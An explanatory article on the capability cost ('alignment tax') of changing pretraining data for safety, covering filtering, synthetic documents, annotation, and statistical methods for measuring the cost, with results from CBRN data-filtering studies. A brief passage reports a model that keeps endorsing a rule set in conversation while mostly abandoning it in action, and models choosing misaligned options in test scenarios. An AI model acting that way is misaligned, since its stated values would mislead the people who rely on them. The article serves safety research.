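# What alignment pretraining costs in capability, and how its costs and benefits change with scale

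## The alignment tax and the ways of intervening in pretraining

A large language model is a program that continues text, and most of what it can do comes from its training text. In alignment pretraining, developers choose or change the text used in the first stage of training to make the model's behavior safer, as well as to shape what it can do. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) use the term for the study of how pretraining data shapes a model's dispositions. In a broader sense, it also includes keeping knowledge of dangerous subjects out of the model.

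Changing pretraining data to improve a model's alignment may have drawbacks. The model cannot learn from text that its developers removed, and extra text takes up training time. Someone also has to write, sort or rewrite the text. Safety researchers call these drawbacks the alignment tax, or the safety tax.

### The stages of training

Training starts with pretraining. Developers split an enormous body of text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each position the model assigns a probability to every token that could come next, and the training procedure adjusts the model's parameters (the numbers inside it that training sets) so that the token that did come next would get a higher probability. The procedure drives down the loss, which is the average negative logarithm of those probabilities over N tokens:

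$$L(\theta) = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{t=1}^{N} \log p_\theta(x_t \mid x_1,\dots,x_{t-1})$$

Here θ is the model's parameters and x_t is the token at position t. A model that always gave the right token a probability of one half would have a loss of about 0.69, and a perfect predictor's loss would be zero. Alignment pretraining usually keeps this formula and changes either the text, x, or which tokens count toward the sum.

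*Reinforcement Mid-Training* (2025) describes pretraining as giving a model fluency and broad knowledge of the world. Developers often train on trillions of tokens, according to *Pre-training LLM without Learning Rate Decay Enhances Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026), and recent production systems use hundreds to thousands of tokens per parameter. About 20 would make the best use of a fixed training budget, but developers go far beyond that on purpose because a small model trained on a lot of text is cheaper to run than a larger one.

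The term "midtraining" is recent and has no agreed definition. *OctoThinker* (2025) says it reportedly originated in an OpenAI job description from mid-2024. *Midtraining Bridges Pretraining and Posttraining Distributions* (2025) defines it as any phase between pretraining and post-training that uses less data than pretraining and more than post-training. In practice, developers switch from general web text to a smaller, higher-quality mixture. They also lower the learning rate (the size of each adjustment to the model) quickly to near zero, as *ReMiT* (2026) describes. *A Survey on LLM Mid-Training* (Tu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) lists the usual aims as improving mathematics, coding, reasoning and the handling of long documents.

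Alignment researchers have adopted midtraining, a short stage of training on selected documents before any chat training, but their definitions differ. In *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (Minder, Moskvoretskii and colleagues, 2026), it is the cooldown at the end of pretraining. *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining* (Baines, Bostock and colleagues, 2026) starts from a finished pretrained model and continues training it on a half-and-half mix of alignment documents and ordinary pretraining text.

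Post-training is all the training after pretraining, and it turns a model that continues text into an assistant that answers some questions and refuses others. In supervised fine-tuning, the model imitates example conversations. Preference training shows it pairs of answers and pushes it toward the better one, and reinforcement learning rewards it for outputs that score well.

Post-training, the stage that turned the models into assistants, accounted for around 1% of the training tokens for the 6.9-billion-parameter models that Tice and colleagues built. Pretraining used 500 billion tokens of web text, and midtraining used another 50 billion tokens, including 1 billion of multiple-choice questions. Supervised fine-tuning then used about 4 billion tokens from 2.15 million conversations, and preference training used 270,000 pairs of answers. Frontier laboratories do much more post-training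 than this, especially reinforcement learning for reasoning, which Tice and colleagues left out.

Minder and colleagues argue that post-training comes too late to give a model its values properly, and that values added then can be a thin layer over habits the model already has. They build on the persona selection model, a hypothesis that pretraining teaches a model to imitate many characters found in its corpus and that post-training assembles the assistant out of them. The hypothesis remains unsettled, but if it is right, it makes sense to put a good character into the corpus early.

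### From a delay to a tax

The idea of an alignment tax began as a claim about time. Yudkowsky (2017), in *Aligning an AGI adds significant development time*, argued that safe advanced AI needs extra code and extra testing, and that its builders cannot do everything the fastest way. (AGI is artificial general intelligence, a system with broad abilities.) In the full essay, on the Alignment Forum, he compared two projects with the same ideas and similar computing resources. One hurries where it can but keeps a better than 25% chance of success, and the other cuts every corner. He expected the careful project to need at least 50% more time, or two more years, whichever is less. He argued mostly by analogy, for example to NASA software, which cost a hundred times the usual amount per line. The 50% figure was a judgement about superintelligent systems, and no one has measured it.

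*Pop Culture Alignment Research and Taxes* credits one alignment researcher, Yudkowsky, with the idea of an alignment tax and another, Paul Christiano, with popularising the term. *Alignment Tax*, a reference entry on the forum LessWrong, defines it as the extra cost of an aligned system relative to an unaligned alternative, including money, developer time, compute and lost performance. At one extreme, alignment costs nothing, so nobody has a reason to deploy the unaligned version. At the other, aligning the system makes it useless. According to the entry, reality probably lies between these extremes.

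The most useful breakdown is in Jan Leike's *Distinguishing three alignment taxes*, which LessWrong linked to in January 2023. Leike, then at OpenAI, separated performance taxes (the aligned model scores worse), development taxes (researcher time, compute, payment for human feedback) and time-to-deployment taxes (the time until the model is good enough to release). For work on pretraining data, it helps to split the development tax in two, because training compute and data preparation behave quite differently.

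Minder and colleagues ran a classifier over a corpus of roughly 500 million documents, then had a separate model write short comments for 51.4 million of them. The comments came to 2.7 billion tokens, or 0.55% of the training mix, so they added almost no training compute. Most of the effort went into scoring the whole corpus, writing the comments, and keeping them up to standard with a human-checked procedure.

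Leike guessed that developing InstructGPT, OpenAI's early instruction-following model, cost 5–20% as much as developing GPT-3, the model it was built on, and he noted that most of this cost did not depend on model size. Such a cost becomes a smaller share of the total as models grow, but the cost of scoring every document in a corpus rises with the size of the corpus.

For the performance part, researchers have written sharper definitions. Wang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models*, define the safety tax by its effect: training a finished model further on safety data, they write, "will inevitably sacrifice model general performance", in problem solving, coding and conversation among other things. They trace the trade-off back to image classifiers, which lost accuracy when researchers trained them to resist adversarial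 noise. *Safety Alignment as Continual Learning* (2026) turns the tax into a subtraction:

$$\text{tax} = S_{\text{before}} - S_{\text{after}}$$

S is a model's score on a set of general tests, measured once before safety training and once after. *SAVeR$^2$* (2026) makes the same comparison for reasoning alone, so there is no tax if the reasoning score does not fall.

The word "inevitably" in the survey's definition seems too strong. The alignment tax is a difference, so it can be zero or negative, and a negative tax means the safety measure left the model more capable. In *EvalSafetyGap*, Ulurmak and Kurban (2026) reviewed work on the trade-off between safety and usefulness and concluded that it is a reason to measure both together, not to assume a loss.

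This comparison is harder to make for pretraining. In post-training, anyone can test the same model before and after the change. To measure the effect of changing the pretraining corpus, researchers have to train a second model on the unchanged corpus, and each full run in Tice and colleagues' suite took about 20,000 hours on an Nvidia H100 chip. Because of the expense, they also did not repeat runs with different random seeds, so they could not say how much two models trained with the same recipe would differ by chance. A loss in quality can be expressed as a lower score or as equivalent compute, which is the compute an unmodified model would need to do equally badly.

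### Three ways to change the data

Minder and colleagues divide earlier work roughly into methods that modify harmful text and methods that add good text. Deleting a document and rewriting it have different drawbacks, so it is better to divide the methods into three families.

The first intervention is removal, in which developers filter the corpus and either drop the flagged text or keep it in place but exclude it from the loss. Tice and colleagues used a blocklist to remove discussion of AI systems, and it flagged 9.3% of their pretraining data.

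The second way to intervene is addition. Developers have models write synthetic documents that show an AI acting well, such as news stories, papers or fiction, and mix them into the corpus. In Tice and colleagues' main experiment, these documents made up about 1% of the tokens.

The third is rewriting or annotation, in which developers keep the harmful text but recast it, tag it, or attach a comment to it. Minder and colleagues inserted a reflection into about one document in ten. Each reflection was in the first person, in the voice of the assistant they wanted, and cited a constitution, a written statement of the assistant's values.

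### Not knowing and not doing

Developers use these methods for two purposes. One is to remove a capability, so that the model lacks certain knowledge, such as how to make a pathogen more dangerous. The other is to instil a disposition, so that the model behaves in a certain way whatever knowledge it has.

A model can retain its knowledge of a set of rules but stop following them. Baines and colleagues midtrained a model on documents about a fictional shipping business whose dispatchers follow a charter of fair rules. They then fine-tuned it on examples where following the charter and chasing profit led to the same choice. When the two motives later conflicted, the model followed the charter 90% of the time. When they repeated the fine-tuning with 2% of the examples favouring profit, the figure fell to 13%, though in conversation the second model still recited and endorsed the charter about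 as often as the first. The setting is artificial, but it shows that tests of what a model knows are weak evidence of what it will do.

Of the two purposes, filtering is also less suited to shaping a disposition, because deleting bad examples doesn't teach the model what to do instead. Tice and colleagues tested this with two-option scenarios, and they wrote no synthetic documents for one set of the questions. On that held-out set, the ordinary base model picked the misaligned option 40% of the time. Removing AI discussion cut the rate to 22%, and adding positive documents cut it to 6%. The gap is wide, though these are multiple-choice answers from a fairly small model, so they measure inclination more than conduct.

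The purposes should also scale differently. Removal is a matter of how much dangerous material gets through. Suppose a filter misses one relevant document in a hundred. In a corpus ten times as large it leaves ten times as many behind, and a larger model may well learn more from each. A stricter filter catches more of them but also takes more harmless text from neighbouring subjects, and the model pays for that in general ability. (The subject a filter is meant to remove is the forget domain, and the subjects it should leave intact are the retain domain.)

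The number of good examples needed to instill a disposition may not be a fixed fraction of the corpus. Tice and colleagues found that inserting synthetic documents only near the end of training had nearly the same effect as spreading ten times as much such text over the whole run. They leave open whether a fixed quantity would be enough for much larger models. A disposition also has to survive post-training, which the charter-following disposition did not.

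### Why the price matters

According to LessWrong's entry, Christiano saw two ways of dealing with the tax: developers can be willing to accept it, or researchers can reduce it. Leike doubted that developers would accept it. In a market where several companies sell similar models and customers switch easily, he thought that even a 10% performance tax might be prohibitive, because customers who care about the lost ability would go to a competitor with a less aligned model. His example was DALL·E 2, OpenAI's image generator, which launched with tighter restrictions than Stable Diffusion and Midjourney and saw less use, though he cautioned that this was only a correlation. Tice and colleagues count complicated implementation as part of the tax, alongside lost capability. Developers are much more likely to adopt a measure that adds some documents to an existing data mix than one that needs a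 new training algorithm.

Leike also argued that the alignment tax matters far less for AI systems that do alignment research, because they need not compete for customers. If such work would cost 1% of what a new model costs to develop, a 1,000% tax would raise that to only 11%. The tolerable tax therefore depends on a model's use, and it is lower for most models because they are sold commercially.

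Mistakes in pretraining are harder to undo than mistakes in fine-tuning. A team that dislikes the result of its fine-tuning can go back to the base model and try again, but a team that filtered too much chemistry out of its pretraining data has to train further on the missing text or start over. This is a large part of the appeal of midtraining. Tice and colleagues made one variant by training a finished base model on 1 billion more tokens, half of them synthetic, whereas starting over would have taken 550 billion.

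The capability loss has to be measured separately for each way of changing the data, and at more than one scale, because a loss that is tolerable in a small model may grow or vanish in a large one. The safety benefit has to be measured the same way, because the same loss is more worthwhile if the benefit grows with model size and less worthwhile if post-training removes it. It also matters who is affected and when. The pretraining team bears the expense of filtering or writing documents, while any saving on later safety training goes to the post-training team. Any lost capability affects users for as long as the model stays in service.

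## How a capability cost is measured

Researchers measure the capability cost of changing a training corpus by comparing two models' loss on unseen text, comparing their scores on benchmarks (fixed sets of test questions), or converting a gap in loss into an amount of compute. For each method, they also need to know how much two models trained by the same recipe would differ, because a smaller difference may be due to chance.

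### Loss and perplexity

To compare finished models, researchers compute the loss, also called cross-entropy, on text that neither model saw. Many papers report perplexity instead, which is the exponential of the loss:

$$\text{PPL} = e^{L}$$

A loss of 0.69 gives a perplexity of 2, which means the model is on average as uncertain as if it were choosing between two equally likely tokens. A loss of 3 gives a perplexity of about 20. Adding 0.01 to any loss raises perplexity by about 1%. Raising a loss of 3 by 1% adds 0.03, which raises perplexity by about 3%. Loss and perplexity are both averages per token, so they can be compared only between models that split the same text into tokens in the same way.

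The measured cost of filtering depends on which text is used to compute the loss. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (Rathi and Radford, 2026) filtered medical content out of pretraining as a harmless stand-in for dangerous knowledge. It then measured loss separately on medical articles, biology articles, and papers from other fields, after using a language model to remove stray medical documents from the non-medical sets. The filter is supposed to raise the loss on medicine, so its cost is any rise in loss on the other two sets. A single average over web text would have mixed the two effects.

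Loss responds to small changes, and it works for models too weak to answer questions. Rathi and Radford got no usable signal from benchmarks on their smaller models, so they relied on loss there. They also saw that testing with loss somewhat favours one of their methods, which leaves flagged tokens out of the training loss, so they gave their largest models exam questions as well.

Allen-Zhu (2025), in *Physics of Language Models*, objects more broadly that loss is an unreliable proxy for ability. For example, Mamba, an alternative to the usual transformer design, often reaches a lower perplexity early in training by memorising quickly, but does poorly at complex reasoning. That example applies less here, because a filtered model and its baseline normally share a design. But ordinary text draws on many skills at once, so average loss can stay the same while one of those skills gets worse.

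### Benchmark accuracy

Benchmark accuracy is the share of test questions a model gets right. It is closer to what users care about, but it can only show a capability loss in a model that does better than guessing, which scores 25% when each question has four options.

Accuracy also depends on how well the model has learned the format. Rathi and Radford trained their largest models, at 1.8 billion parameters, on 122,000 practice questions, which raised accuracy on held-out questions of the same kind from 23% to 66%. Most of that ability must have come from pretraining, but it did not show up in the raw model's accuracy in that format. They also used a method that needs no practice, in which they computed the loss of each answer's text after the question and took the answer with the lowest loss as the model's choice.

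Every benchmark score has a sampling error, because the questions are a sample of those the authors could have written. If a model has probability p of answering each of n independent questions correctly, the standard error of its score is

$$\text{SE} = \sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

IFEval, a test of whether a model follows explicit instructions, has 541 prompts. At a score of 62%, its standard error is about 2.1 percentage points. MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering 57 subjects, has about 14,000 questions, so its standard error at the same score is about 0.4 points. A 95% confidence interval extends roughly two standard errors on either side of the score, or about 4 points for IFEval and 0.8 for MMLU. Halving the standard error requires four times as many questions.

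A tax is the difference between two scores, and both have errors. If the errors were independent, the standard error of the difference would be √2 times that of a single score, and two IFEval scores would have to be nearly 6 points apart to rule out chance in the choice of prompts. In practice both models answer the same prompts, so only the prompts where one succeeds and the other fails affect the difference. For example, if that happens on 10% of the prompts for two models with similar scores, the standard error of the difference is about √(0.1/541), or 1.4 points, and a 3-point gap begins to be distinguishable from chance. This calculation requires the results for each prompt, but many papers publish only the totals.

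A 1-point cost is therefore too small to detect on IFEval and near the limit of what MMLU can detect. Averaging many benchmarks reduces the error, though it can hide a loss confined to one subject. Adding questions doesn't help if the benchmark tests the wrong thing.

### Equivalent compute

It is hard to tell whether a rise in loss from 2.50 to 2.53 is a large drop in capability. Equivalent compute, the amount of training compute an unmodified model would need to reach the same loss, expresses the gap in units that developers already budget in.

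Rathi and Radford give the steps in an appendix. They first train unfiltered baseline models of several sizes and plot loss against training compute, with both axes logarithmic. The points lie close to a straight line, which means that the baseline's loss follows a power law:

$$L_b(C) = k\,C^{-\alpha}$$

Here C is compute, k is a constant, and α says how quickly loss falls as compute grows. Next they train a filtered model with compute C_f and record its loss, L_f. They then look for the compute C_b at which the baseline has that same loss. Setting k·C_b^(−α) equal to L_f and solving gives

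$$C_b = \left(\frac{k}{L_f}\right)^{1/\alpha}$$

The constant k drops out if one divides by C_f and uses the baseline's own loss at that compute, L_b(C_f) = k·C_f^(−α):

$$\frac{C_b}{C_f} = \left(\frac{L_b(C_f)}{L_f}\right)^{1/\alpha}$$

In an invented example where α is 0.1 and the filtered model's loss is 1% above the baseline's, the ratio is (1/1.01)^10, or about 0.905. The filtered model is as good as a baseline trained with 90.5% of the compute, so filtering has in effect wasted 9.5% of the training compute. The ratio depends strongly on α. For the same 1% gap, it would be about 0.82 if α were 0.05 and 0.95 if α were 0.2.

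The ratio can be written with either compute figure on top. Rathi and Radford's appendix defines "relative compute slowdown" as baseline compute divided by filtered compute, which is below 1 when filtering hurts performance. Their headline result, a 7000× slowdown on medicine, uses the inverse. In the invented example, equivalent compute of 90.5% is the same result as a slowdown of 1.105×.

The power law above has no floor, so it implies that enough compute would bring the loss to zero. Real text is not fully predictable, and many scaling laws therefore add an irreducible loss, L∞, that no amount of training removes:

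$$L_b(C) = L_\infty + k\,C^{-\alpha}$$

The ratio then compares only the parts of the two losses above the floor:

$$\frac{C_b}{C_f} = \left(\frac{L_b(C_f) - L_\infty}{L_f - L_\infty}\right)^{1/\alpha}$$

The exponent also has to change, because the new curve must fit the same measurements. In the invented example, suppose the baseline's loss is 2.5 and the floor is 1.5. For the two curves to have the same slope at that point, α has to be 0.25 instead of 0.1.

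| Filtered model's loss, relative to baseline | Equivalent compute, no floor (α = 0.1) | Equivalent compute, floor at 1.5 (α = 0.25) |
|---|---|---|
| 1% higher | 90.5% | 90.6% |
| 10% higher | 39% | 41% |
| Twice as high | 0.10% | 0.67% |

The floor hardly matters for the small gaps expected on subjects a filter should leave alone, but it changes the answer almost sevenfold for the large gaps expected on the removed subject. Rathi and Radford limit this problem by interpolating between baseline models they trained, so the line only has to be accurate between neighboring baselines. Very large ratios still depend on very small models. If compute grows roughly with the square of model size, as it does when data and parameters grow together, a baseline trained with 1/7,000 of the compute of their largest would have about 22 million parameters, which is between the two smallest sizes their appendix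 lists, 13 million and 61 million.

Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, use a closely related measure, which they call the compute ratio. They evaluate one baseline model about 100 times during its training, fit a power law to loss against training step, and find the step at which the curve reaches the modified model's final loss. They leave out the floor because a loss below it would not correspond to any amount of baseline compute. Without it, every positive loss does, including losses lower than the baseline's. They also use the curve to convert the baseline's own final loss to a step, so that an error in the fit largely cancels.

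Rathi and Radford compare the filtered model with a smaller model trained to completion, while Roland and colleagues compare it with a model of the same size partway through training. A figure of 90% therefore has a similar but not identical meaning in the two papers. Allen-Zhu's objection applies to both versions of the measure, since both are calculated from loss.

### Variation between training runs

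A benchmark's sampling error does not include the variation between training runs. Training starts from random parameters and takes the data in a random order. A number called the seed determines both, so the same recipe gives a slightly different model when the seed changes. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026), a fine-tuning study, kept the data, recipe and 1,000-question benchmark fixed and changed only the seed. The scores varied roughly twice as much as sampling error would suggest, and the researchers concluded that they had been reporting differences too small for their test to detect.

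Pretraining loss varies fairly little between runs. *Scaling Repeated-Data Pretraining* (2026) reports losses of around 3 for 1.5-billion-parameter models trained on three separately sampled pools of a billion tokens, with standard deviations between 0.0002 and 0.0032 depending on the settings. At α = 0.1, the largest of these standard deviations is equivalent to about 1% of compute, so even a handful of runs can be enough to detect a capability cost equivalent to a few percent of compute.

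Benchmark scores are much noisier than loss. In *Pretraining Transformers with Quantized Softmax in Attention* (2026), two baselines that differed only in their seed had losses about 0.001 apart on web text, but their scores were 1.57 points apart on LAMBADA, which tests whether a model can predict the last word of a passage. The modification under test, a less compute-intensive way of calculating attention, raised the loss on one set of Wikipedia text with one seed and lowered it with the other. Allen-Zhu trained 1.3-billion-parameter models on 100 billion tokens with eight seeds and found that randomness alone could change accuracy by 2–4%. He considers 2% gains at that scale often meaningless.

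An average over several benchmarks varies less between runs than a score on a single benchmark. *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training* (2025) repeated the last 10% of a 1.6-billion-parameter run on three separate sets of data. The average of ten tests had a standard deviation of 0.1 points, while scores on an easy science test ranged from 73.8% to 75.1%. The three runs shared their first 90%, so these figures probably understate the variation between fully separate runs.

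Some differences are large enough to detect despite the noise. *ReScraper* (2026) trained a 400-million-parameter model five times on each of two cleaned web corpora. The average benchmark scores were 0.154 and 0.142, with a standard deviation of about 0.004 in each group. The worst run on the better corpus beat the best run on the other, so one run of each would have been enough to identify the better corpus. A difference a quarter as large would have been too small to detect from single runs.

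When a study selects data partly at random, the selection adds variation to the results. In *The Lexical Imprint of Pre-training Data* (2026), this variation was up to 0.56 points on the benchmark average, about as much as the training seed contributed, but the methods ranked the same for every selection. In *PolyPythias*, Van der Wal, Lesci and Müller-Eberstein (2025) made 45 new training runs at five model sizes, from 14 million to 410 million parameters. Training was mostly very consistent across seeds, but some runs were outliers. A researcher with one run per condition cannot know whether that run is an outlier.

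The obvious remedy is to train each model several times, and even three runs buy little precision. In *The Token Before the Value Is the Key* (2026), the researchers paired each modified model with a baseline that had the same seed and looked at the differences. With n pairs whose differences have standard deviation s, the smallest average difference that counts as significant at the 5% level is

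$$d_{\min} = t \cdot \frac{s}{\sqrt{n}}$$

For three pairs, t is large, at 4.30, because three values give a poor estimate of s. The smaller models had 79 million parameters and s was 1.55 perplexity points, so d_min was 3.85. The baseline's perplexity was about 39.5, so the experiment could not reliably detect a change smaller than about 10%. Five pairs with the same s would halve d_min.

Most pretraining teams nevertheless train one model per condition to save money, as Tice and colleagues did. In *Synthetic Pre-pretraining Survives Scale, but Not as a Grammatical Prior* (2026), training a small model of 3 billion parameters on 21 billion tokens took about 1,136 GPU-hours. Testing five conditions with three seeds each would take fifteen such runs for a single model size. Researchers therefore tend to measure the variation between seeds on small models, where it is cheaper. The *ReScraper*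 team did so only at their smallest size, and Roland and colleagues ran three seeds for most of their models but only one each at 2 billion and 5 billion parameters. According to *Welfare, Improvability, and Variance* (2026), the *PolyPythias* models are the only public set with both several pretraining seeds and several checkpoints (copies saved during training), as far as its authors know. The largest of these models has 410 million parameters.

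Researchers can also use a single run to estimate how much a benchmark score varies between seeds, which takes less compute than training several models. *Signal and Noise* (2025) found that the variation in a score over the last few checkpoints of one run closely tracks the variation from initialisation (R² of 0.82) and from data order (0.86). If a score fluctuates at the end of training, a second seed would therefore probably give a different score too. Averaging scores over checkpoints, as the synthetic pre-pretraining study did, smooths out some of this variation, but it cannot correct for a run that went unusually well or badly as a whole.

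### Data-matched baselines

A data-matched baseline is a control model trained on the same tokens in the same order, except for the intervention. Researchers use it to separate the effect of the changed data from the effects of a different amount of training or a different mix of subjects.

Filtering shows why this is needed. Suppose a filter drops 10% of the corpus and the developers train on what remains. Under the invented power law with α = 0.1, the 10% reduction in training alone raises the model's loss by about 1.1%, even if the missing text was worthless. If the developers replace the missing text with other text, the amount of training matches, but the filtered model sees more of every other subject, which may hide part of the capability cost. Masking gives the closest match because the flagged tokens stay in the text, so every other token keeps its position. The model still learns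 from fewer tokens, but that is part of the intervention.

When a method adds documents to the training data, the control should get the same number of extra tokens of ordinary text. Otherwise a gain could come from the extra training rather than the documents' content. The synthetic pre-pretraining study used this type of control. It trained some models briefly on strings of matched brackets before ordinary text, and gave others the same extra stage on text prepared like the ordinary corpus. For 3-billion-parameter models on one of the corpora, accuracy on HellaSwag, a test of choosing the most likely ending to a passage, was 3.6 points higher after the brackets and 0.3 points higher after the control stage. The control result makes it possible to estimate how much of the 3.6 points came from the extra steps.

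Matching the data does much less to reduce the noise. *Pre-training under infinite compute* (2025) includes a direct test, with 300-million-parameter models trained on 200 million tokens and five runs per setting. The standard deviation of the loss was 0.0082 when both the starting parameters and the data order varied, 0.0076 when only the data order was fixed, and 0.0072 when only the starting parameters were fixed. Either source of randomness alone produced nearly as much variation as both together. Allen-Zhu also found large swings in benchmark results when he fixed the data and varied only the starting parameters.

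Training the baseline and the modified model with the same seed helps somewhat more. In *The Token Before the Value Is the Key*, it cut the leftover variation in perplexity by about 30%. The rest remains because a small change early in training makes the two models develop differently, and changing the data is such a change.

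## What filtering whole documents costs

Filtering out whole documents reduces a model's capability when the filter removes useful text by mistake, and when the model has fewer distinct tokens left to learn from. Sorting the corpus also takes compute and labelled examples.

Most of the public measurements come from two experiments published in August 2025. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues trained 6.9-billion-parameter models on data from which they had removed text related to biological threats. In *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*, Chen, Tucker and colleagues at Anthropic removed information about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons from pretraining data.

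### How a document filter works

The filter that takes the least compute is a word list. O'Brien and colleagues had Llama 3.3 70B, an openly available language model, extract specialist terms from 15,231 papers on the target subject and then check each term a second time. The final list had 6,178 terms, and they flagged any document containing at least two of them, which was 8.42% of the pretraining documents.

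A word list can't distinguish a virology paper from a news story about an epidemic. A classifier, which is a model trained on labelled examples, can do better because it scores the text as a whole. O'Brien and colleagues trained a small classifier, ModernBERT-Large, on 198,184 labelled documents and ran it only on documents that the word list had flagged. They split long documents into chunks and removed the whole document if any chunk scored above the threshold.

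Developers choose the classifier score at which they remove a document. O'Brien and colleagues set this threshold at 0.0105, so they removed a document if the classifier gave it even a 1% chance of being on the target subject. Chen and colleagues used 0.939. The two numbers aren't comparable because classifiers spread their scores differently. A threshold means little without the shares of harmful and harmless documents it removes.

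Developers who remove documents have to decide what to train on instead. O'Brien and colleagues repeated some of the remaining documents, so that every model trained on 550 billion tokens. If the flagged documents were of average length, the filtered models trained on about 9% of the remaining pretraining text twice. The share is probably higher, since a long document is more likely to contain two listed terms. Chen and colleagues instead started from a larger pool of documents, so their filtered and unfiltered datasets were equally large. Their comparison therefore doesn't measure any capability lost from having less data. A developer that already trains on all the good text it can find has no larger pool to draw on.

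### Harmless text lost by mistake

Precision is the share of flagged documents that are harmful, and recall is the share of harmful documents that the filter flags. Lowering the filter's threshold raises recall and usually lowers precision.

In an invented corpus of one million documents, 10,000 (1%) are harmful. At a low threshold, a filter flags 98% of the harmful documents and 8% of the harmless ones. At a high threshold, it flags 80% of the harmful documents and 0.5% of the harmless ones.

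| | Low threshold | High threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful documents removed | 9,800 | 8,000 |
| Harmful documents left in | 200 | 2,000 |
| Harmless documents removed | 79,200 | 4,950 |
| Recall | 98% | 80% |
| Precision | 11% | 62% |
| Share of the corpus removed | 8.9% | 1.3% |

Harmless documents outnumber harmful ones 99 to 1, so a filter with even a modest error rate on them removes many more harmless documents than harmful ones. At the low threshold, eight of every nine removed documents are harmless. Going from the high threshold to the low one catches 1,800 more harmful documents but also removes 74,250 more harmless ones, or about 41 for each. The harmless documents removed are mostly on subjects close to the harmful ones, so if harmless biology made up 5% of this corpus, the 79,200 lost at the low threshold could include all of it.

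For a filter with recall r that flags a share f of harmless documents, in a corpus where a share π is harmful,

$$\text{precision} = \frac{r\,\pi}{r\,\pi + f\,(1-\pi)}$$

Precision measured on a test set is therefore a poor estimate of precision on the web, where π is much smaller. A classifier with 94% precision and 94% recall on a balanced test set wrongly flags 6% of harmless documents. At the same threshold, its precision falls to about 14% on a corpus that is 1% harmful.

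O'Brien and colleagues' word list had 98% recall and 58% precision on test documents derived from labelled papers, but more than two-fifths of those documents were on the target subject, a far higher share than on the web. A better guide to its precision on web text is a set of about 75,000 web documents it had flagged, which Llama 3.3 70B labelled as training data for the classifier. Only about 11% were labelled as on the target subject. If those labels are right and the sample is representative, about 1% of the corpus is on the target subject, and the word list removed some 30 million harmless documents out of 410 million. That is about 7.5% of the corpus, close to the low-threshold column above.

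The team over-filtered on purpose because it worried more about missing harmful documents than about removing harmless ones. Still, the classifier's mistakes look odd. A random sample of the midtraining documents that the word list flagged and the classifier then removed included a report on oil prices during the COVID-19 pandemic, an encyclopedia entry on a basketball tournament that the pandemic cut short, and a forum question about protecting software from reverse engineering. The classifier probably also makes mistakes on translation exercises, since the team trained it only on English. At a threshold of 0.5 instead of 0.0105, the same pipeline removed 0.94% of the pretraining documents.

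A better classifier would reduce these losses, but it can't eliminate them while it filters whole documents. Harmful knowledge can be confined to a few sentences of a long text, and Rathi and Radford point out that discarding the whole document also discards the harmless tokens around those sentences. Token-level filtering is meant to avoid this. Developers also have to decide what counts as harmful, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes that this depends on context.

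Chen and colleagues compared six ways of scoring documents. The cheapest matched names from a list of sensitive terms, and FastText, a simple classifier, looked at words and pairs of words. Another method compared how predictable a document was for an ordinary model and for one specialised in harmful text. The remaining ones used language models with a written set of rules, either trained on examples or simply prompted. The team ranked the methods by F1 score, the harmonic mean of precision P and recall R:

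$$F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P+R}$$

Claude 3.5 Sonnet, prompted with the rules, scored highest at 0.96, but it was too expensive to run over the whole corpus. The team instead used a much smaller model trained on labelled examples, which scored 0.94. They then tried adding Sonnet as a second check after the small model. The model trained on the resulting data did slightly better on the harmful questions than a model trained without any filtering, although the filtering was meant to make it do worse.

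The likely reason is that the F1 scores came from synthetic documents, which Sonnet had written as answers to harmless and harmful exam questions. Real web pages look different, so a filter's test score may not predict its effect on a corpus well. Chen and colleagues read samples of the documents their filter flagged and found that the samples matched the information they wanted to remove. This checks the filter's precision but doesn't show how many harmful documents it missed.

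### What happened to the models' scores

O'Brien and colleagues measured the removed knowledge with WMDP-Bio, a public multiple-choice test on subjects related to biological threats. Choosing the longest answer every time gives 46% accuracy on this test, compared with 25% for guessing. They therefore dropped 405 questions that three other models had all answered correctly from the answer choices alone, which left 868. In a second version, with 1,076 questions, the model scored each answer separately without seeing the others.

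They trained one unfiltered model and four filtered ones, which covered every combination of filter (the word list alone or with the classifier) in pretraining and midtraining. The general tests were MMLU, PIQA (everyday physical reasoning), LAMBADA and HellaSwag. All scores are percentages.

| Filter in pretraining | Filter in midtraining | WMDP-Bio, options shown | WMDP-Bio, options hidden | MMLU | PIQA | LAMBADA | HellaSwag | General average |
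|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | 43.0 | 36.3 | 44.9 | 76.4 | 47.1 | 55.8 | 56.0 |
| Word list | Word list | 35.4 | 24.4 | 43.2 | 75.7 | 47.3 | 55.9 | 55.5 |
| Word list | Word list and classifier | 34.0 | 26.8 | 44.8 | 76.9 | 54.1 | 55.8 | 57.9 |
| Word list and classifier | Word list and classifier | 35.3 | 25.7 | 43.9 | 78.4 | 51.8 | 55.4 | 57.4 |
| Word list and classifier | Word list | 36.8 | 25.2 | 43.2 | 77.2 | 48.9 | 55.7 | 56.2 |

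All four filtered models scored at or near chance when the options were hidden. With the options shown, their margin over guessing was between a third and a half smaller than the unfiltered model's. Some of the remaining margin is probably test-taking skill, because the filtered models also did well on questions that a model can answer without reading them.

The general scores hardly changed, and the largest change was a gain. In the third row, LAMBADA rose by 7 points, which accounts for nearly all of that model's higher average. This gain is probably noise, because the unfiltered model's LAMBADA score varied between experiments. In a separate experiment in the same paper, it scored 51.9% before any further training, nearly 5 points more than in the main results, while the filtered model scored almost the same both times. Compared with this second baseline, the filtered model gains only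 about 2 points on LAMBADA and loses 1 point on MMLU instead of 0.1.

The clearest sign of a cost is on MMLU, where both models whose midtraining data was filtered with the word list alone lost about 1.7 points. The two whose midtraining data also went through the classifier lost 0.1 and 1.0. This makes sense because 23% of the midtraining mixture was academic papers, and most of the documents the filters removed were either academic papers or web pages. The classifier let the team restore flagged documents that it judged acceptable and keep the share of scientific text about the same. The gap is larger than MMLU's sampling error, but each condition had only one run, and different seeds could produce much of the gap.

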